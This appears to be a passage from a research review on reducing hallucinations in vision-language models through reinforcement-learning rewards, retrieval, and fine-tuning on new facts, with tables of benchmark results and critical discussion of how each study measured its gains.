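| Model | Clear characters (%) | Unclear characters (%) | Final answer (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.8 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 30.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.9 | 34.6 | 33.5 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after fine-tuning | 49.7 | 57.3 | 49.7 | 52.2 |
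| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after fine-tuning and GRPO | 55.5 | 61.3 | 57.4 | 58.1 |

The 28-point lead over GPT-4o is a difference in average text similarity, not in the share of answers without a hallucination, although the paper calls it an improvement in "hallucination-free accuracy". For the food label, writing "54.1g" instead of leaving a space changes one character in five, so the final answer still scores 0.8. Fine-tuning alone produced 22 of the 28 points, and reinforcement learning added about six.

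GPT-4o's 22.8% on clear characters also suggests that the test measures more than hallucination. GPT-4o can read clear text, as it scored 180, 167 and 163 points on three ordinary reading tests, compared with 180, 179 and 183 for the trained model. It probably lost many points on the benchmark because it had not learned the required way of labelling characters. The improvement over the original Qwen model is uncertain because the results table lists identical scores in all 16 columns for that model and the 72-billion-parameter model in the same family, which looks like a copying error.

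The comparison between rewards is more informative because those models had all received the same fine-tuning. When GRPO rewarded only accuracy on clear characters, the score on unclear ones dropped from 57.3% to 44.2%. When it rewarded all three parts, that score rose to 61.3%.

Nobody could know the hidden digit from the picture, so the benchmark doesn't test rare knowledge. Whether a model can name a glacier in a clear photograph depends on the model, so annotators can't label the question as answerable or unanswerable in advance. *REIN* (2026) instead estimates the limits of a model's knowledge during training. The model answers each question K times. If at least one answer is correct, the question counts as within the model's knowledge, and the reward penalises the model for declining to answer it.

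A lucky guess can count as knowledge here, as it can under Min and colleagues' rule of one success in eight attempts, so this training could punish a model for admitting that it didn't know. *REIN* acknowledges that the estimate depends on the model, the number of attempts and how it samples answers, and does not establish whether the knowledge is absent from the weights.

### Errors that people do not notice

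A model that hallucinates less can still mislead people if its remaining errors are harder to spot. *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 2,728 questions and statements about images. Sixty-five volunteers judged the items, five per item, with 20 seconds to decide whether a statement matched its image. The paper classed a false statement as an obvious hallucination if at least 80% judged it correctly, and as an elusive one if at most 40% did, or if 60% did but the median response took more than 12 seconds. For a picture of a boat under a cloudy sky, 80% rejected the claim that the sky was cloudless, but only 20% rejected the claim that the boat was wooden.

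They trained three models with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips groups of answers that are all right or all wrong. They also trained versions with a reward they call DAPO-V, which gives 1 for a correct answer and

−λ(1 − a) / h

for a wrong one. Here a is the share of volunteers who judged the statement correctly, h is the share of training items that have such ratings, and λ is a weight that the software raises when hard-to-notice errors exceed a set budget and lowers when they do not. A mistake about the boat's material costs four times as much as one about the sky. The judge that grades answers rejects unnecessary refusals, so the model can't earn this reward by declining to answer.

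To measure how evenly training reduces the two kinds of error, Pang and colleagues calculate

S = (O₁ − O₀) / (1 − O₀) − (E₁ − E₀) / (1 − E₀),

where O is accuracy on obvious hallucinations, E is accuracy on elusive ones, and 0 and 1 mean before and after training. Each fraction is the share of earlier errors that training removed. Plain DAPO removed 53% of the obvious errors of Qwen2.5-VL-3B but only 23% of its elusive ones, so S is about 30 points.

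| Model | Obvious: before / DAPO / DAPO-V (%) | Elusive: before / DAPO / DAPO-V (%) | S: DAPO / DAPO-V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.5 / 76.6 / 77.7 | 27.9 / 44.5 / 54.2 | 29.8 / 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.0 / 82.6 / 82.9 | 37.9 / 58.9 / 64.7 | 14.8 / 6.5 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 53.4 / 80.6 / 82.0 | 32.7 / 56.8 / 65.1 | 22.6 / 13.2 |

Plain DAPO improved accuracy on both obvious and elusive hallucinations in every model. Whether it neglected the elusive ones depends partly on the measure. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained more percentage points on elusive hallucinations than on obvious ones (21.1 against 16.6), but S is still positive because the model had more elusive errors to remove. DAPO-V's benefit on elusive hallucinations is clearer. It was 5.8 to 9.7 points more accurate on them than plain DAPO, and removing the penalty for hard-to-notice errors eliminated that advantage.

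Pang and colleagues then had LLaVA-OneVision describe images before training, after DAPO and after DAPO-V. They collected 100 sentences containing hallucinations from each version and showed them to ten people who did not know which version had written them. The ten people noticed 70.0% of the original model's errors, 60.0% after DAPO and 77.2% after DAPO-V. They also spent the longest on the DAPO sentences, at 13.2 seconds on average.

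This can happen without the model learning to deceive anyone. If training corrects the obvious errors first, the remaining ones will be harder to notice. The total number of unnoticed errors could still fall. LLaVA-OneVision's overall error rate on the questions was 39.3% before training, 22.7% after DAPO and 21.0% after DAPO-V. As a rough illustration, if people overlooked errors in those answers as often as they did in the descriptions, about 12 answers in 100 would contain an unnoticed error before training, 9 after DAPO and 5 after DAPO-V.

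The study probably exaggerates how often such errors occur in ordinary use, because its prompt told the models to describe the images "boldly" and to make specific guesses about unclear details. It also concerns details that anyone could in principle check against the picture, such as whether a hat is a beret or a beanie. A wrong name for a glacier could be even harder to notice, since most people would not recognise the glacier either.

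DAPO-V's gains were also much smaller outside the researchers' own dataset. On MMMU, which requires academic knowledge, the three models gained only 0.7 to 1.1 points over their original versions. All the training changed only the backbone, so the models must have learned to make better use of the visual tokens they already received.

### Whether any of these rewards added knowledge

The methods improved different things, and only one of these studies focused on difficult factual questions.

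| Method | What the tests mainly require | Main source of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| PAPO | Reading diagrams, counting and reasoning | More correct answers |
| *VES-RFT* | Detecting everyday objects | More correct answers and fewer invented objects |
| Pan and colleagues | Detecting objects and understanding videos | More correct answers |
| *KnowRL* | Recalling difficult facts from text | More refusals |
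| He, Zhang and colleagues | Reading damaged documents | Better labelling and fewer guesses |
| DAPO-V | Checking visible details | More correct answers |

None of these studies shows improved accuracy on facts the model lacked. That would require identifying those facts before training, leaving them out of the training questions, and testing them again afterwards. The closest test is SimpleQA in *KnowRL*, where the model failed almost all of the questions before training and its share of correct answers did not rise. The closest test with images comes from Min and colleagues, whose reward for spotting telling details added less than two points on the rare names in WorldVQA.

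A score also gives a model less information than the correct answer would, as one of Ren and colleagues' comparisons illustrates. Supervised fine-tuning raised the DeepSeek model's correct answers on SimpleQA from five to 23 out of 300. The model also refused less often, but that can't explain the whole increase, because its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 2.1% to 8.4%. Refusing less often also made it hallucinate more, and its wrong answers rose from 234 to 250. *KnowRL* made the model hallucinate less but didn't increase its correct answers.

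## Supplying the missing knowledge by retrieval or further training

If missing knowledge is the limit, supplying it should correct errors that thinking and rewards don't fix. Developers can put the knowledge in the prompt, by giving the model a search tool, or in the weights, by training on new facts. The cleanest tests use things that appeared after a model's training ended, such as a new car, because the model can't have learned what they look like, whereas it may have learned something about the rare names in Kimi's WorldVQA benchmark.

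### How a search starts from a photograph

For the question about the glacier's country, a retrieval system works roughly as follows:

1. It searches for what the picture shows. It can compare the photograph's vector with those of stored pictures, or the model can guess a name and send it as a text query.
2. It collects the text that goes with the matches, such as captions and encyclopedia articles.
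3. It ranks these passages and keeps the few that seem most relevant.
4. The model answers with the photograph, the question and the passages in its context.

Retrieved passages can supply knowledge missing from a model's weights, but only if the search finds the right subject. Suppose a model is shown a photo of a glacier and asked, "In which country is this?" Searching for the text of the question finds nothing useful. If the model wrongly guesses "Grey Glacier" and searches for that, it retrieves accurate articles about that glacier and answers "Chile", with a source that makes the mistake harder to doubt. Searching by image avoids the guess, but may return a photo of a different glacier in similar light.

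Jiang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Multimodal Models Confront Evolving Knowledge*, measured how much the type of search matters. They collected 9,422 items from 2024 onwards, about half of them news stories and half new entries in Wikipedia. One question shows a Xiaomi SU7, an electric car, and asks which company makes it. A model that had never seen one answered "Porsche". These are the results for LLaVA-1.5, a model from 2023:

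| What the model received | New Wikipedia entries (%) | News (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Picture and question only | 2.2 | 7.4 |
| Passages found from the question's words | 9.5 | 37.3 |
| Passages found from the picture | 31.8 | 19.3 |
| Passages found from both | 41.3 | 40.1 |
| A passage that contains the answer | 55.4 | 56.8 |

Questions about news often contain useful search terms, but searches about new cars, people and buildings have to rely mostly on the picture.

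Commercial systems had the same trouble finding evidence. GPT-4.1 scored 39.6% with its own web search and 75.0% when the researchers supplied a sufficient passage, which cut its errors by more than half. Some of the remaining 25% may not be real errors, because the grading required the expected answer to appear word for word.

### New things with and without search

*Seeking and Updating with Live Visual Knowledge* (Fu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similar benchmark, LiveVQA, built from news articles, videos and academic papers published between April 2024 and May 2025. Some questions ask only what a picture shows, and others take several steps to answer.

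GPT-4.1 answered 16.5% of the naming questions correctly without search, 15.6% with text search, and 33.4% with a tool that could also search by image. (The paper's separate figures for news, videos and papers average 37%.) On questions with several steps, the same tool raised its accuracy from about 4% to 30%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers and had more recent training data, but it answered only 15.3% of the naming questions correctly without search. Reasoning evidently didn't make up for the missing knowledge, though the two models differ in other ways too.

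The gain from search is somewhat inflated. Fu, Peng and colleagues removed test questions that half of a group of four models, including GPT-4.1, could already answer, which lowers the scores without search by design. On news pictures, over two fifths of GPT-4.1's improvement in naming came from naming people. Without search, it named 6% of the people, while Gemini 2.5 Pro named 46%. OpenAI's models often refuse to identify faces, so search may have reduced refusals as well as supplied missing knowledge.

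Models that lacked the knowledge hallucinated at different rates. Without search, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemma 3 27B each answered about 13% of the whole test correctly. But Claude answered 22% of the questions incorrectly and left 64% unanswered, while Gemma answered 64% incorrectly and left 24% unanswered.

*Worldwide LiveVQA* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a successor benchmark, covers ten languages and events from August to December 2025. Without search, the 15 models tested performed near chance. With search, their accuracy in English was nearly double that in other languages. Search helps only when the tool finds relevant reports and the model can read them, and news from Tokyo or Cairo often appears first in Japanese or Arabic.

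### Rare things are also hard to look up

Retrieval also helps with older but obscure subjects, though models still do worse on them than on well-known ones. The retrieval system in *Salient Knowledge Pathways* scored 30.7% on InfoSeek, a large set of questions about specific species, landmarks and other things, while LLaVA-1.5 without retrieval scored 13.7%. Both use a 7-billion-parameter backbone, but the retrieval system also had extra training, so we can't attribute all of the gain to retrieval.

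The clearest comparison of common and rare things is still the system's drop in accuracy from ViQuAE's most viewed subjects to its least viewed. The exact figures are doubtful, because the same paper reports a best overall score of 37.4% on ViQuAE, lower than the 41.2% it reports for even the rarest subjects. Different scoring methods might explain this, but the finding that accuracy drops is more reliable than the size of the drop.

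Retrieval is difficult partly because the system has to find the right subject in the image. On InfoSeek questions where the subject filled less than a tenth of the image, a single search using the whole image returned the right passage in the top four results 43% of the time. Searching separately for different regions raised this to 71%, but the final answers improved by only 4.3 points. For subjects mentioned fewer than ten times in Wikipedia, the system usually picked out the right region but retrieved mostly irrelevant passages.

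### Searching only when the model needs to

Searching for every question is slow, and irrelevant results can mislead a model that would have answered correctly by itself. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Knowledge Boundary of Vision Large Language Models by Sampling-Based Inference*, trained a judge to decide when to search. For Qwen-VL-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, they did the following with about 340,000 questions:

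1. The model answered each question 30 times without searching.
2. A text-only model compared every answer with the reference and graded it from 1 (wrong) to 5 (correct). The average grade is s.
3. The researchers turned s into a training label. One version of the judge learned a yes-or-no label, which depends on whether s falls below a threshold. The other learned a graded need for search, which is 6 − s.
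4. They fine-tuned a copy of the model to predict the label from the image and the question.

If a model names the glacier correctly in seven of 30 attempts and is plainly wrong in the rest, s is (7 × 5 + 23 × 1) / 30 ≈ 1.93, and the need for search is about 4.07 out of 5. All the sampling happens during training, so the judge runs only once for a new question.

They tested the judge on 600 questions from six datasets, only some of which required outside knowledge. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

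| When the system searches | Questions searched (%) | Score from an AI grader | Score from matching words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 34.4 | 26.1 |
| Always | 100 | 38.6 | 32.4 |
| When the untrained model asks to | 12.7 | 35.0 | 27.2 |
| When the yes-or-no judge says so | 76.8 | 39.6 | 32.7 |
| When the graded judge says so | 49.3 | 39.9 | 31.0 |

The graded judge halved the number of searches and cut the time spent before answering by 31%. It scored 1.3 points higher than constant searching on one measure and 1.4 points lower on the other, so searching less appears to have reduced accuracy little, if at all. On NoCaps, a set of pictures to caption, constant searching lowered the AI grader's score from 50.1 to 30.4. The graded judge avoided this loss because it never searched on NoCaps.

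The term "knowledge boundary" is too strong for what the method measures, because a low average can also come from misreading the picture or from poor recall. The judge trained on Qwen-VL-7B-Chat's answers also worked for GPT-4o, a much stronger model. GPT-4o scored 51.4 without search, 52.9 with constant search and 54.1 with the yes-or-no judge. The judge has probably learned which kinds of questions are hard for most models, such as those about recent news, more than what one particular model knows.

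### What reasoning adds to a search

Reasoning is more useful once a model can search, because it can help the model decide whether a search is needed, turn the picture into a useful query, and check whether the results concern the right thing. According to *Glance-or-Gaze* (2026), the MMSearch benchmark tests some of these abilities separately. Its 300 questions have answers that were not in current models' training data, and it scores how well a model rewrites the question as a query, ranks the results and summarises what it finds. *MM-DeepResearch* (2026) adds that answering the questions depends on small visual details and on checking where noisy results come from.

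In the glacier example, a model could notice that the pages it found describe Grey Glacier as flowing into a lake with a different shoreline, then reject the name and search again. Without a search tool, a model with the same doubt could only guess again.

Without training, models do not judge well whether they need to search. When Chen, Wang and colleagues asked Qwen-VL-7B-Chat to make this decision, it answered yes for only 14% of the English questions in Dyn-VQA, a set that includes questions with fast-changing answers. Searching for every question raised its score on the English questions from 21.6 to 34.9. The experiment provides little evidence about how well models form queries, because for Dyn-VQA the researchers used queries that people had already written.

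Good reasoning also can't replace a good search tool. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 has the same training cutoff as GPT-4.1. On LiveVQA, o3 used its own image search and answered 15.8% of the multi-step questions correctly, about half the share that GPT-4.1 got right with the dedicated image-and-text search tool. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may reason and search better.

A model can lose points for checking evidence. In *MMKU-Bench*, Fu, Du and colleagues (2026) took facts that two models already knew and had GPT-4o invent different answers, for instance moving an animal's habitat from Canada to Germany. Given passages with the new answers, Qwen2.5-VL-7B repeated them 69% of the time, compared with 79% for facts about new things. Because the new answers were false, a model that doubted the passages would have been right, though Fu, Du and colleagues see the lower rate as difficulty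 in accepting updates.

### Training new things into the weights

Fu, Du and colleagues also compared retrieval with training on the same new facts. They trained two models on subjects that appeared in Wikipedia between February and November 2025, then tested the models with different pictures and reworded questions. The last two rows show accuracy on two hallucination benchmarks before and after this training.

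| Test | Qwen2.5-VL-7B (%) | InternVL2.5-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| New facts, before training | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| New facts, after training | 18.2 | 17.4 |
| New facts, with the right passage in the prompt | 79.4 | 76.0 |
| POPE, before → after | 86.4 → 75.6 | 89.6 → 82.9 |
| HallusionBench, before → after | 65.2 → 28.2 | 67.9 → 59.8 |

Knowledge helped far more in the prompt than in the training data, and training made both models worse on questions they used to get right. The comparison favours the prompt because the researchers chose the passage themselves instead of relying on a search that could fail to find it.

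Scores on the hallucination benchmarks fell partly because training on new facts weakened the model's ability to follow instructions. Jiang and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.5 for a one-word answer on whether a picture showed C++ code. Before the training it said yes, but afterwards it wrote about a program from 1984 running on a 1950s computer. That reply was a hallucination, but scoring software that accepts only "yes" or "no" would mark it wrong regardless of whether the model recognized the picture's content. Mixing in some of the model's original training data, equal to 10% of the new data, raised its POPE score from 74.2% to 86.5%, almost its original level.

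A model can also memorise a training photograph without learning what the object looks like. Huang and colleagues found that training on new visual knowledge improved recall, but the improvement was fragile when they reworded the prompt or rotated or flipped the picture. A person who had learned to recognise the SU7 would still recognise it in a mirror image.

Jiang and colleagues found that adding one more real photograph of each thing in training raised accuracy on new things by about 43%, while training on rotated copies cut it by almost half. A second photograph adds information that a rotated copy doesn't, such as another side of a car or a different street. This fits the idea that visual knowledge comes from varied pictures paired with a name.

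Facts also don't transfer readily between text and pictures. Fu, Du and colleagues trained models on text that named a thing, such as the video game *Battlefield 6*, and then asked about it using a picture. They also tried the reverse. Models generally did best when both training and testing used pictures, so teaching a model new facts in text can create a new linking failure.

### When new facts damage old ones

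Work on text-only models had already suggested that training on unfamiliar facts could cause hallucinations. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested this with Google's PaLM 2 in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They called a fact unknown if the model never produced it across ten different prompts, counting its most likely answer and 16 sampled answers to each. They then fine-tuned the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

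The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and its accuracy on the test fell as it learned them. A simple equation fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u.

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model now reproduces, and u is the same share for unknown facts. A model that has learned a training set of only known facts should score about 44%, and one that has learned a training set of only unknown facts should score about 29%.

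The damage extended to facts the model had reliably recalled. After long training on unknown facts alone, it correctly answered only 56% of the questions it had previously got right under every prompt, compared with 96% when training stopped early, before it had learned many of the unknown facts. Stopping early or removing unknown facts therefore avoids most of the harm, but the model doesn't learn those facts.

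Later studies, some of which *Stick to What You Know* (2026) summarises, found the same effect in long answers and in ordinary instruction data. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause by training models on invented biographies. Learning new facts weakened the models' attention to the person's name in a question, and a small amount of familiar material at the end of training largely restored that attention.

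Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trace most of the damage from fine-tuning on new facts to interference between similar entities. Teaching a model that an invented city called "Bergadena" is in Greece led to mistakes about real cities such as Milan. Teaching it the same kind of fact about codes like "Loc_fcfb42" did almost no harm, even with a million new facts. If the problem were a lack of room in the weights, or a general habit of answering without knowledge, training on the codes should have caused damage too.

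The proposed remedy penalizes the model when its predictions drift from those of an earlier copy of itself. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered accuracy on known facts by about 15 points, from a peak of 93%. With the penalty, accuracy fell by about 2 points, and the model learned nearly as many new facts. Models can therefore learn new facts while losing little accuracy on known ones, at least for short facts in small text-only models.

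None of these studies tested whether pictures interfere with each other in the same way. If they do, teaching a model to recognise one more Patagonian glacier could make it worse at naming the others, because the glaciers look so alike.
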